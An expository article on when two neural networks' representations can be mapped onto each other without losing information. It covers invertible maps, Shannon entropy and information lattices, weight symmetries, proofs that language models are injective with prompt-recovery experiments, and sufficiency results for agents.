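# When two neural networks' internal representations can be mapped onto each other without losing information

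## Activations, representations and measures of information

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing numbers through layers. Two networks trained separately on the same task can produce the same outputs even though their internal numbers look nothing alike. Those numbers may still encode the same information in different ways, in which case each network's internal numbers can be computed exactly from the other's. Researchers study whether this holds by proving theorems that guarantee it under stated conditions and by running experiments on trained models.

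### Layers, activations and representations

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a network as a chain of functions, f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾. Each function is a layer of units, or neurons, and takes the previous layer's output as its input. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of trained weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

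The activations of a layer are the numbers its units output for a given input. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, researchers often read activations from the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shared channel that runs through the whole model. At each position in the text, it holds a vector that is the sum of the embedding of the input token (a word or piece of a word) and everything the model's blocks have added so far.

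A layer's representation is the function that maps each input to the layer's activations, considered over a stated distribution of inputs. Researchers sample this function by running N inputs through the network and recording the activations in a table with one row per input and one column per unit. The distribution matters because two image networks might encode the same information about photographs but different information about X-rays, and a comparison that used only photographs would not reveal the difference.

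### Two codes for one pair of numbers

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and all four possible inputs are equally likely. Network 1 has a layer with activations (a, b), and Network 2 has a layer with activations (a+b, a−b).

| Input (a, b) | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
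| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

Over these inputs, each unit in Network 2 has a correlation of about 0.71, up to sign, with both a and b in Network 1, so a researcher who paired off the units one by one would find only a moderate resemblance. Yet the two layers contain the same information. If s is the sum and d is the difference, then a = (s+d)/2 and b = (s−d)/2, so anything that can be computed from one layer can also be computed from the other. A network that kept only s would lose information, because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give s = 1 and no later calculation could tell them apart.

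Whether such translations exist between real models matters to interpretability researchers, who study the internals of networks, usually one model at a time. A finding about one network's internals carries over to another only if some map links their activations. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used the name universality for the hypothesis that analogous features and circuits form across models. They wrote that if it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Barez and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which the representations themselves converge, from weak universality, in which only the algorithms recur. They find the strong version less well supported, and warn that under the weak one even a complete understanding of one model may fail to generalise. *Toward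 a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of when a claim about one model should hold for another.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied directions in a language model's activations that detect whether a text is true or whether a review is positive. They could not use one model's direction in another because the two models' activation spaces have different dimensions and axes. So they fitted a map between the spaces on neutral text, using no information about truth or sentiment. Detectors transferred through this map kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own detectors.

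### Kinds of map

A map is injective if it takes different vectors to different vectors. Whether a map is injective depends on the set of inputs considered. The map from (a, b) to a+2b gives 0, 2, 1 and 3 on the four inputs in the table, so it is injective on those inputs. It is not injective over all pairs of real numbers, because (2, 0) and (0, 1) both give 2.

A map is invertible if a second map undoes it. An injective map is invertible on the set of values it reaches, since each of those values comes from exactly one vector.

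An affine map z ↦ Mz + c multiplies a vector z by a matrix M and then adds a constant vector c. If c is zero, the map is linear. The translation from Network 1 to Network 2 is linear, and its matrix M has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). A square matrix has an inverse exactly when its determinant is not zero. The determinant of M is 1·(−1) − 1·1 = −2, so M has an inverse. Multiplying M by itself gives twice the identity matrix, so the inverse is M/2, which recovers a and b from s and d. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) has determinant zero. Both of its outputs are multiples of the sum a + b, so the difference can't be recovered from them.

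An orthogonal map is a linear map that preserves all lengths and angles, such as a rotation or a reflection. M stretches every vector by a factor of √2, so M is not orthogonal, but M/√2 is. Subtracting b from the first coordinate undoes the map (a, b) ↦ (a+b, b), but no rescaling makes this map orthogonal, because it reduces the right angle between (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 45 degrees. A permutation only reorders the units, as in (a, b) ↦ (b, a).

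Every permutation is orthogonal, every orthogonal map is an invertible linear map, and every invertible linear map is an invertible affine map. Klabunde and colleagues describe the invertible affine maps as the most general group that researchers typically consider, though some invertible maps, such as cubing every activation, are not affine.

Whether a change of code affects the rest of the network depends on the next operation. If the next layer begins by computing Wz, feeding it Mz and replacing its weights W with WM⁻¹ gives the same result. Klabunde and colleagues credit Raghu and colleagues with using this argument to treat representations that differ by an invertible linear map as equivalent. A nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately can give different results after a change of code. ReLU turns Network 1's activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). In Network 2's code the same vector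 is (0, 2), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so it still translates back to (1, −1) rather than (1, 0). Barez and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis. They write that no operation singles out the axes of the residual stream in this way, so rotating them preserves the relevant computation.

Layers in different models often differ in width, and a matrix that maps between layers of different widths has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker fitted a separate map in each direction. A wider layer can still hold all the information in a narrower one. For example, the activations (a, b, a+b) contain the same information as (a, b), and dropping the third value recovers the pair.

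### Measuring information in bits

Some re-encodings lose a little and some lose a lot, and a unit of information makes the difference measurable. It comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory. The entropy of a random variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each. Let X be the input in the example above. Its four values each have probability ¼ and contribute ¼ × 2, so H(X) = 2 bits. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, offer a concrete reading: the smallest average number of yes-no questions that will pin down X lies between H(X) and H(X) + 1. Here two questions suffice, one about a and one about b.

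Entropy depends on the probabilities of the values as well as how many there are. The sum s is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, which gives H(s) = ¼·2 + ½·1 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Z), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z. If s is 0 or 2, it determines the input. If s is 1, which happens half the time, two equally likely inputs remain, and identifying the right one takes 1 bit. So H(X|s) = ½ × 1 = ½ bit.

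Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty that Z brings:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z).

The mutual information is 2 − ½ = 1.5 bits for the sum and 2 bits for the full layer of either network, since each layer determines the input completely. It is symmetric, so X carries as much information about Z as Z does about X.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), measures how much information Y adds about X when Z is already known. The difference d alone carries 1.5 bits about the input, as does s. When s is known, d adds only the missing ½ bit, because s already contains much of the information in d.

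Conditioning can also increase mutual information. Polyanskiy and Wu illustrate this with exclusive-or, which applies to the same four inputs. Let e be 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. Knowing e alone leaves a equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(a;e) = 0. But once b is known, e determines a, so I(a;e|b) = 1 bit. A researcher who inspects units one at a time could therefore miss information that a layer's units carry only in combination.

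A continuous quantity can have infinite mutual information with itself. A normally distributed number does, as Polyanskiy and Wu point out, because an exact description of it would take infinitely many bits. For the same reason, mutual information can be infinite between a continuous input and the activations of a noiseless network that copies it. Two ways to avoid this are to measure information about a discrete property of the input, such as its category, and to assume some noise in the activations. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) do both in *Category learning in deep neural networks*. They draw inputs from a probability distribution, treat the activations as slightly noisy random variables, and measure how much information the activations carry about a finite set of categories. They show that minimising the standard training loss for classifiers, averaged over the whole distribution, implies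 maximising the mutual information between the category and the activations just before the decision layer.

### Why invertible maps preserve information

No function of Z can carry more information about X than Z does. This is the data processing inequality:

I(X; f(Z)) ≤ I(X; Z).

The proof splits the information that Z and f(Z) jointly carry about X in two ways:

I(X; Z) + I(X; f(Z) | Z) = I(X; f(Z)) + I(X; Z | f(Z)).

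Z determines f(Z), so I(X; f(Z) | Z) is zero. Conditional mutual information is never negative, so I(X; f(Z)) cannot exceed I(X; Z). The equation also shows that the processing loses exactly I(X; Z | f(Z)). For example, reducing Network 2's layer to s lowers the information from 2 bits to 1.5, and the lost ½ bit is what the full layer would add if only s were known. In a network without noise, each layer is a function of the layer before, so information about the input can decrease from one layer to the next but cannot increase.

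Now let f be invertible. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* use the inequality twice, once for f and once for its inverse:

I(X; Z) ≥ I(X; f(Z)) ≥ I(X; f⁻¹(f(Z))) = I(X; Z).

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so I(X; f(Z)) must equal it too. The argument does not require f to be linear, or even easy to compute. Rotating a layer's activations or encrypting them with a known key leaves their mutual information with any property of the input unchanged.

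Conversely, Polyanskiy and Wu prove that a function of a discrete variable with finite entropy keeps all of that entropy only if the function is one-to-one on the values that occur. But a function can keep all the information about one property of its input without being one-to-one. For example, the variable e, which records whether a and b differ, has 1 bit of entropy. The sum s carries that whole bit, since a and b differ exactly when s = 1, even though s has the same value for two of the four inputs.

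Two representations can carry the same number of bits without being equivalent. The sum s and the difference d each carry 1.5 bits about the input, but neither determines the other. When s is 1, d may be 1 or −1, and when d is 0, s may be 0 or 2. H(d|s) and H(s|d) are therefore both ½ bit. Lossless equivalence requires both to be zero, because each representation must be a function of the other.

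## Exact equivalence: each representation can be computed from the other

Let M₁ and M₂ be the representations of two networks on the same inputs. They are losslessly equivalent if there are two functions, φ and ψ, such that

M₁ = φ(M₂) and M₂ = ψ(M₁) almost surely.

"Almost surely" means with probability 1 when the inputs come from the stated distribution, so inputs that never occur don't count. The definition puts no other condition on φ and ψ, so they need not be linear, smooth or easy to compute.

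*An information theoretic condition for perfect reconstruction* (Delsol, Rioul and colleagues, 2023) gives this definition for any two discrete random variables and proves that it amounts to a one-to-one correspondence. If a value m of M₁ occurs with positive probability, then φ(ψ(m)) = m. Likewise, ψ(φ(m′)) = m′ for any value m′ of M₂ that occurs with positive probability. So ψ pairs each such value of M₁ with exactly one such value of M₂, and φ reverses the pairing.

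They also give a test that uses a table of joint probabilities, with a row for each value of M₁ and a column for each value of M₂. M₁ and M₂ are equivalent exactly when every row and every column has a single nonzero entry. In the earlier example, where Network 1 has activations (a, b) and Network 2 has (a+b, a−b), the table is four by four, and each row and column has a single nonzero entry of ¼. The sum s and the difference d are not equivalent to each other, because the row for s = 1 has two nonzero entries.

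### The partition of inputs

The same relation can also be described by how representations group inputs, without referring to the activations themselves. A representation puts two inputs in the same group if the layer gives them identical activations, and these groups form its partition of the inputs. Network 1 puts each of its four inputs in its own group. A layer that kept only s would make three groups, with (0, 1) and (1, 0) together.

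If there are finitely many inputs and each has positive probability, two representations are losslessly equivalent exactly when they partition the inputs into the same groups. Hunt, Sands and Stucki (2022) state in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* that, for any two functions M₁ and M₂ on the same inputs, M₁ is a function of M₂ exactly when every group of M₂ lies inside a group of M₁. The equivalence follows from applying this result in both directions.

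If M₁ = φ(M₂), then two inputs with the same M₂ also have the same M₁, so every group of M₂ lies inside a group of M₁. Conversely, if every group of M₂ lies inside a group of M₁, then M₁ is constant on each group of M₂. We can then define φ to map the value of M₂ on each group to the value of M₁ there, which gives M₁ = φ(M₂). If each representation can be computed from the other, every group of either partition lies inside a group of the other, so the two partitions are the same.

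Hunt and colleagues illustrate this with two short programs that report whether a number is even. One returns 1 or 0, and the other returns the word "Even" or "Odd". Their outputs differ, but both programs divide the whole numbers into the same two groups.

The partition depends on which inputs can occur, not on how often they occur. Two layers that are equivalent on a set of photographs remain equivalent if some photographs become more frequent, even though the entropy of both layers changes. A small set of inputs allows few inequivalent representations. Four inputs can be partitioned in 15 ways, so on those inputs any layer of any network, whatever its width, is equivalent to one of 15 representations.

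*Semantic Compression with Information Lattice Learning* (2024) extends the partition view to countably infinite sets of inputs. It identifies information in general with a σ-algebra, which for a representation is the collection of events whose occurrence can be determined from its activations. Continuous inputs, such as images with real-valued pixels, need this more general definition.

### Shannon's information elements

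The idea goes back to Shannon's three-page note *The lattice theory of information* (1953), which dealt with communication systems in which several sources operate at once. A count of bits was not enough for these systems because two quite different sources can have the same entropy, so entropy "can hardly be said to represent the actual information" (quoted by Hunt and colleagues). Shannon therefore defined the information in a signal as whatever is common to all the signals obtainable from it by "reversible encoding operations" (quoted in Li and Chong's *A Group Theoretic Model for Information*, 2007), and called this an information element. Li and Chong compare it to a message that someone sends in English and an interpreter passes on in German. In these terms, Network 1 and Network 2 hold the same information element in two codes.

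One information element is at least as rich as another if the second is a function of the first. Under this order, any two elements have a join, which is the pair taken together, and a meet, which is the richest element that is a function of each. The elements therefore form a lattice.

The sum s and the difference d illustrate both operations. Their join is the pair (s, d), which determines the input. To find the meet, Delsol and colleagues link a value of s to a value of d whenever the two occur together, then group the values connected by chains of links. Both s = 0 and s = 2 occur with d = 0, while s = 1 occurs with d = 1 and d = −1. This gives two groups, so the meet is the variable e, which records whether a and b differ. Both s and d determine e exactly, since e = s(2−s) and e = d².

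In this example the meet has 1 bit of entropy, which equals the mutual information between s and d. Li and Chong point out that the meet's entropy can be far lower than the mutual information. Two representations can therefore have high mutual information even when any quantity that can be computed without error from each of them separately has almost no entropy.

Few people read the note. Hunt and colleagues found about 150 citations of it, a thousandth of the number for Shannon's 1948 paper. According to a count they cite, all but ten of these were intended for the 1948 paper. Researchers who study how programs leak secrets later rediscovered the lattice several times.

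### Why one map is not enough

Suppose a third network has a layer with a single unit, ReLU(a+b−1), which outputs 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for the other three. A map fitted from Network 1 to this layer could reach zero error, because the unit's formula is itself such a map. No map can recover Network 1's representation from this layer, because three inputs produce the activation 0 and any function of that activation gives the same result for all three. On average, the layer loses ¾ × log₂3, or about 1.19, of the original 2 bits.

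An error-free map in one direction establishes only that any two inputs with different target representations also have different source representations. In the extreme case, the target is a dead layer, which outputs zero for every input and can therefore be predicted perfectly from any network's representation.

Delsol and colleagues describe repairing such a loss by numbering the inputs within each merged group, here from 1 to 3. The unit's activation and this number together determine the input, and their meet is empty, so the number repeats nothing that the activation already provides. The numbering is not unique, since the inputs in a group can come in any order.

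### Classes of map

A researcher who wants to carry a finding from one network to another usually needs more than an arbitrary bijection between their representations. *Properties from Mechanisms* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2021) makes this requirement explicit by specifying a family of bijections, A. Two encoders agree "up to A" if some member of A maps the output of one to the output of the other.

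Their analysis shows that some training goals barely constrain the representation. An autoencoder is a network that learns to encode an input and then rebuild it from the code. Even perfect rebuilding determines the encoder only up to an arbitrary invertible map, because the decoder can undo that map. If the code must also evolve by a known law, such as the motion of bouncing balls, then only maps that commute with the law remain, for example a change of units from metres to inches.

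The families that matter most for comparing networks are these:

| Maps allowed | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Any bijection | The partition of inputs, and the bits of information about any property of them | Which inputs lie close together |
| Continuous, with a continuous inverse | Also limits and connectedness | Distances and straight lines |
| Invertible affine | Also straight lines, midpoints, and whether a flat boundary separates two groups of inputs | Lengths and angles |
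| Orthogonal | Also lengths and angles, and hence nearest neighbours | Which unit carries what |
| Permutation with positive rescaling | Everything in the affine row, each unit's ranking of the inputs, and which activations are zero | The order and scale of the units, and hence distances |

The first four rows go from loosest to strictest. The last row is a special case of the affine row but falls outside this order, because a permutation with rescaling is orthogonal only if every scale is 1.

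In a space of two or more dimensions, a continuous map with a continuous inverse can move any finite set of points to any other distinct positions. So on a finite sample of inputs, requiring continuity alone doesn't rule out any bijection between layers of the same width. It does so only when combined with a limit on how much the map may stretch or compress distances.

### Changing the code without changing the network

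A network's own weights supply many exact equivalences, because the next layer can absorb any invertible linear change of code. In a network with a linear hidden layer, z = Ux, and output y = Vz, replace U with GU and V with VG⁻¹ for any invertible matrix G. The output is then

VG⁻¹GUx = VUx,

as before. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) gives this argument.

As a numerical example, let U be the identity, so that the hidden layer copies the input (a, b), and let V = (1, 2), so that the output is a + 2b. Let G be the matrix that translates Network 1 into Network 2. The new output weights are VG⁻¹ = (1.5, −0.5). On the input (0, 1), the hidden activations change from (0, 1) to (1, −1), but the output is still 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.

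An invertible matrix for a layer of 1,000 units has a million entries, and small changes to any of them leave it invertible. A deep linear network therefore belongs to a large continuous family of networks that compute the same function. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* concludes that if real networks have this freedom, we should be wary of interpreting single units as features. For example, a network in which one unit represents a particular person's face would have exact equivalents in which no single unit represents it.

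Real networks have much less of it, because of their nonlinear functions. Suppose the hidden layer is ReLU(z). The change of code survives if ReLU(Gz) = H·ReLU(z) for every vector z and some fixed matrix H, since the next layer can then absorb H⁻¹. This condition restricts G severely:

1. Let z be −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Then ReLU(z) is zero, so ReLU(Gz) must be zero too, and column j of G can have no negative entries.
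2. Suppose a row of G had two positive entries, p in column j and q in column k. Let z be t in position j, −1 in position k, and 0 elsewhere. The unit for that row outputs ReLU(tp − q), which stays at zero until t reaches q/p and then rises. But for positive t, H·ReLU(z) is proportional to t and has no such bend.

So each row of G has exactly one positive entry and zeros elsewhere. A ReLU layer allows its units to be reordered and each unit's activation to be scaled by a positive factor, for example by doubling the unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights. It does not allow rotations that mix units, general affine maps or sign flips.

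An exception occurs when the inputs are restricted so that every unit receives a positive number on all of them. ReLU then leaves those numbers unchanged, so any G that keeps them positive will pass.

Other nonlinear functions permit other changes. For example, a tanh unit can switch sign if its outgoing weights do too, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). *Symmetries of Neural Networks* credits Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) with working out the theory of these swaps and sign changes. Ten tanh units can be rearranged and sign-flipped in 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, ways.

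All these changes produce equivalent representations by construction. Two networks trained from different starting points may also have equivalent representations, even if no such change turns one network's weights into the other's.

### Language models are almost surely injective

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations in a transformer language model. This is compatible with layer normalisation discarding each vector's length and attention averaging over many positions, because prompts form a finite set of token sequences. Normalisation maps some different vectors to the same output, but two different prompts need not produce such vectors.

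The theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right, with a fixed vocabulary and maximum prompt length. If the initial weights are drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution, and the model is trained for a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 no two different prompts give the same vector at the last token position of the last layer. This probability is over the random initial weights, whereas in the definition of lossless equivalence it was over inputs.

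The proof begins with a single pair of prompts. Let θ stand for all the weights, and let h(θ) be the squared distance between the two prompts' final vectors. The prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. Every component of the network is real-analytic in its weights, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Therefore h is also real-analytic.

A polynomial in one variable that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so a number drawn from a normal distribution has probability 0 of being one of them. Likewise, an analytic function of many variables is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. So if there is at least one setting of the weights at which the prompts do not collide, the probability that they collide is 0.

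Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they set the weights of all the transformer blocks to zero, so that the embedding at the last position passes through unchanged, and they choose embeddings that make it differ between the prompts. If the prompts differ only at an earlier position, they set one attention head to carry information from the first mismatch to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the union of finitely many sets of zero volume also has zero volume.

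We must still show that training cannot lead the weights into a collision. A gradient step takes θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. The factor by which this map stretches volume is also analytic, and it is not zero at θ = 0, so it is zero only on a set of zero volume. The map therefore cannot send a region of positive volume into the collision set, and neither can any finite number of steps.

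The conditions are mild, but a network can violate them. For example, giving two tokens identical embeddings by hand creates a collision. The activation function must also be analytic. ReLU is not, but Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 language models and found that all of them used analytic functions. A follow-up paper, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025), extends the training argument to smooth optimisers such as Adam, but excludes gradient clipping and low-precision updates, which are common in practice.

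### Searching for collisions and recovering prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained models and model families, including GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two collections of web and other text, and a collection of Python code, and compared the last-token vectors of all pairs, about 5 billion. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. In four of the models for which they list figures, the smallest distance was between 0.001 and 0.029 in the first layer and at least 0.6 in the last.

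A harder test used the ten prompts whose vectors were closest to another prompt's and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma3-1B, and again there were no collisions. In Llama and Mistral, the prompts with the closest vectors were mostly Python snippets that differed by a few newlines at the end.

They also took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and ended each with the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so that the next word was always "dog". The last-layer vectors stayed at least 3.4 apart in all three models tested, so the models kept distinctions that predicting the next word did not require.

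A search of this kind can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. In Gemma3-1B, single-token prompts alone form 34 billion pairs. The experiments agree with the theorem, but the conclusion for prompts in general rests on the theorem.

Injectivity guarantees that an inverse exists but doesn't provide a way to compute it. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers the prompt from left to right, one token at a time. This is possible because the activations at position t depend only on the first t tokens. SIPIT tries candidates from the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed vector at position 1. It then fixes that token and repeats the search at position 2, and so on. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, this takes at most T × |V| trials. SIPIT uses the gradient of the mismatch between the candidate's vector and the observed one to choose which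 candidates to try first.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered every token, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights compressed to 4 bits, SIPIT recovered all 50 ten-token prompts after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find some property of the prompt in a model's activations, the information is still there. This is right for the idealised model, but it depends on which activations the probe reads and how many digits they have.

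### Which activations, and how many digits

The theorem concerns only the vector at the last token of the last layer, but SIPIT needs the vectors at all positions of a layer. Nikolaou and colleagues write that the input can in principle be recovered from the final vector alone, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise starts from the full set of last-layer vectors and treats efficient computation as the remaining difficulty.

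The full set of vectors at any layer is injective too, because it determines the final vector. A single vector at an intermediate layer needs a separate argument. Von Strauss proves that, for each layer, either no setting of the weights makes the last-token vector injective or almost every setting does. Before the first attention block, no setting does, because the vector depends only on the last token and its position, so "the cat" and "a cat" always get the same vector. From the first block onward, an attention head can bring in earlier tokens, and the construction by Nikolaou and colleagues gives one setting that makes the vector injective. It follows that almost every setting does.

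A vector at an earlier position is the same for all prompts that match up to that position, because it cannot depend on later tokens. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem to the model's output, in which the next-token probabilities identify the entire prompt under the same assumptions.

All of this assumes that activations are real numbers with unlimited precision. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues stress in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that actual transformers use a finite number of bits, which makes collisions unavoidable for long prompts. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or nearly 17 bits per token, so there are more possible 4,000-token prompts than possible vectors, and the model accepts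 far longer prompts. Some of these prompts must therefore share a last-token vector. This counting argument doesn't apply to the full set of vectors, because that set grows with the prompt.

For shorter prompts, whether rounding can make two vectors identical depends on how far apart they are. Von Strauss shows that if the smallest distance between any two vectors is m, and rounding moves each vector by less than m/2, they all stay distinct. Rounding each of a vector's d numbers to the nearest multiple of δ moves the vector by at most √d·δ/2, so a step size δ below m/√d is safe. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where m = 0.001 on the tested prompts and √d = 64, that means a step size below about 0.000016. Coarser rounding may also keep the vectors distinct, but this result doesn't guarantee it.

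Von Strauss tested whether rounding activations causes collisions, using 100,000 texts and models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families. No collisions occurred at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits there were a modest number, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none with 4-bit weights, but activations can take many more values when only the weights are compressed than when the activations themselves are rounded to 4 bits.

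### Equivalence by lookup table

If two representations r₁ and r₂ are injective on the same finite set of prompts, each can be computed from the other, so their equivalence adds no information beyond their injectivity. r₂ has an inverse on the vectors it produces, so the function φ = r₁∘r₂⁻¹ maps a vector of the second model to its prompt, and then to the first model's vector for that prompt. This gives r₁ = φ(r₂), and swapping the models gives ψ, with r₂ = ψ(r₁). Both representations put every prompt in its own group, so their partitions are identical. If the models tokenise text differently, the same argument applies to texts instead of prompts, as long as neither tokeniser gives two different texts the same tokens.

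Any two language models that meet the theorem's conditions therefore have losslessly equivalent last-token representations with probability 1, whatever their training data. The theorem also holds before any training, so a capable model's representations are losslessly equivalent to those of a model with random weights, and both are equivalent to the text of the prompt. Lossless equivalence over a set of prompts doesn't distinguish a capable model from an untrained one.

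The map φ may just be a lookup table with a row for each prompt. For ten-token prompts and Mistral's vocabulary of 32,000, the table would have about 10⁴⁵ rows. Given the vectors at all positions, a shorter method is to use SIPIT to recover the prompt from the second model's activations, then feed that prompt to the first model. But computing φ this way includes running the entire first model.

Hunt and colleagues raise a similar complaint about Shannon's lattice. They describe a program that returns 1 for even numbers and runs forever on odd ones. It partitions the numbers the same way as a program that returns 1 for even and 0 for odd, so the lattice treats the two as carrying the same information, even though someone waiting for the first program's answer would never learn that a number was odd. On a finite set of prompts, a lookup table between equivalent representations always exists,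 so the mapping is always computable, but the lattice also doesn't account for how much computation the mapping takes.

A table also gives no output for activations that don't come from its listed prompts. Researchers often steer a model by adding a vector to its activations partway through the computation. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) uses the injectivity result to show that steered activations almost surely match those of no prompt, so a map defined only on activations that come from prompts can't be applied to them. An affine map is defined at every point of the space, so it can carry an intervention from one model to the other.

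The comparison is informative only if the class of maps is restricted, and even affine maps can fit a small sample perfectly when the two representations are unrelated. If the activations on N prompts are in general position in a layer of width d, and N is at most d + 1, some affine map takes them exactly to any N target vectors. For a layer of 4,096 units, a perfect affine fit on 4,000 prompts therefore doesn't show that the two representations are related. Only the map's accuracy on prompts left out of the fit can show that.

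## When equally competent systems must keep the same distinctions

Two language models with injective representations are losslessly equivalent regardless of what they have learned. Equivalence is more informative when both systems keep only the distinctions their task requires. Several theorems show that if two systems perform equally well and keep only the information needed to do so, they must partition their inputs in the same way.

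### Minimal sufficient statistics

The oldest result of this kind comes from statistics. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ, and someone flips it three times. A statistic is any function of the data, such as the number of heads, k. A sequence with k heads has probability θᵏ(1−θ)³⁻ᵏ, whatever the order of the flips. Given that k = 1, the sequences HTT, THT and TTH therefore each have probability 1/3, whatever θ is. A statistic is sufficient if the distribution of the data given the statistic doesn't depend on the unknown parameter. The number of heads is sufficient, so someone estimating θ can keep only k without losing any information about θ.

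The full sequence is also sufficient, and so is k together with the result of the first flip. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. To see that k is minimal, suppose a sufficient statistic T has the same value for two sequences, with k and k′ heads. Because T is sufficient, the ratio of their probabilities, (θ/(1−θ))ᵏ⁻ᵏ′, can't vary with θ, so k must equal k′. Sequences with the same value of T therefore have the same number of heads, which makes k a function of T.

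Minimal sufficient statistics are unique up to an invertible re-encoding. A minimal sufficient statistic is a function of every other sufficient statistic, so if M₁ and M₂ are both minimal and sufficient, each is a function of the other. For example, in a fixed number of coin flips, the number of heads can be computed from the proportion of heads, and vice versa.

### Agents that bet on the future

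In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) extends this kind of argument to agents that can only partly observe their environment. A history h is everything an agent has observed and done so far. The agent's memory M(h) is a function of the history, and its choices depend on the history only through M(h). M is thus a representation whose inputs are histories.

A test T consists of a sequence of actions and a set of outcomes, such as turning left twice and then seeing a door. Let p be the probability that one of these outcomes occurs if the agent takes those actions after history h. Before acting, the agent bets "yes" or "no" on whether one will occur. The better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the worse bet with probability ½ − m, where m = |p − ½| is the margin.

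Regret is the agent's shortfall as a fraction of the best possible success rate. An agent that makes the worse bet with probability w succeeds with probability ½ + m − 2mw, so its regret is

δ = w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

If p = 0.9, an agent that always bets "no" has a regret of 0.89, and one that bets at random has a regret of 0.44. If p = 0.5, both bets have zero regret, so we can't infer from low regret how the agent handles that test. Nayebi therefore considers tests with a margin of at least some fixed threshold γ. On these, the regret is at least c(γ)·w, where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

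Suppose the memory assigns the same state to two histories, h and h′, and some test has a probability of at least ½ + γ after h and at most ½ − γ after h′. The agent must bet "yes" with the same probability q in both cases. It bets on the less likely outcome with probability 1 − q after h and q after h′. These probabilities average ½ for any q, so the average regret over the two histories is at least c(γ)/2.

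Nayebi's Theorem 5 turns this into a bound on the whole evaluation, which draws pairs of histories and tests at random. Both histories in a pair end in the same observation, so the agent can't tell them apart by what it currently observes. Let A be the probability of drawing a pair that the memory merges, together with a test that separates the pair as above. Then

average regret ≥ A · c(γ)/2.

An agent with low regret can therefore merge few histories that call for opposite confident bets.

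### From low regret to equivalence

The theorem sets a minimum for what a memory must distinguish, and Corollary 5 adds a maximum. For each history, write down the correct answer to every test in the evaluation: "yes" if p is at least ½ + γ, "no" if p is at most ½ − γ, and "unsure" otherwise. This list is the history's decision profile. The corollary concerns two agents that face the same evaluation and satisfy three premises:

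1. *Vanishing regret.* Using its memory, each agent can bring its average regret as close to zero as desired.
2. *γ-minimality.* Each memory assigns the same state to any two histories with the same decision profile.
3. *γ-completeness.* If the histories in a pair have different profiles, the evaluation has a positive probability of drawing a test that separates them, with p at least ½ + γ after the first and at most ½ − γ after the second.

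The conclusion is that M₁ = φ(M₂) and M₂ = ψ(M₁) almost surely, which is lossless equivalence on the histories in the evaluation.

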